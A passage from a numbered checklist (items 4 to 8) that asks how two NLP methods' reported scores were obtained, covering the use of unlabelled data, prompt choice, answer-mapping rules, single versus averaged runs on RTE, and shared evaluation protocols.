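4. Did either method use unlabelled data, a helper model or several models combined?
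5. Who chose the prompt, and on which items? Is the score for the best prompt or an average?
6. Did both papers use the same rule to turn outputs into answers?
7. Is each score an average, a single run or the best of several? On RTE's development set, a gap of less than about five points between single runs could easily be chance.
8. Has anyone run both methods under one protocol? If so, use those scores, and check whether the settings suited both methods.
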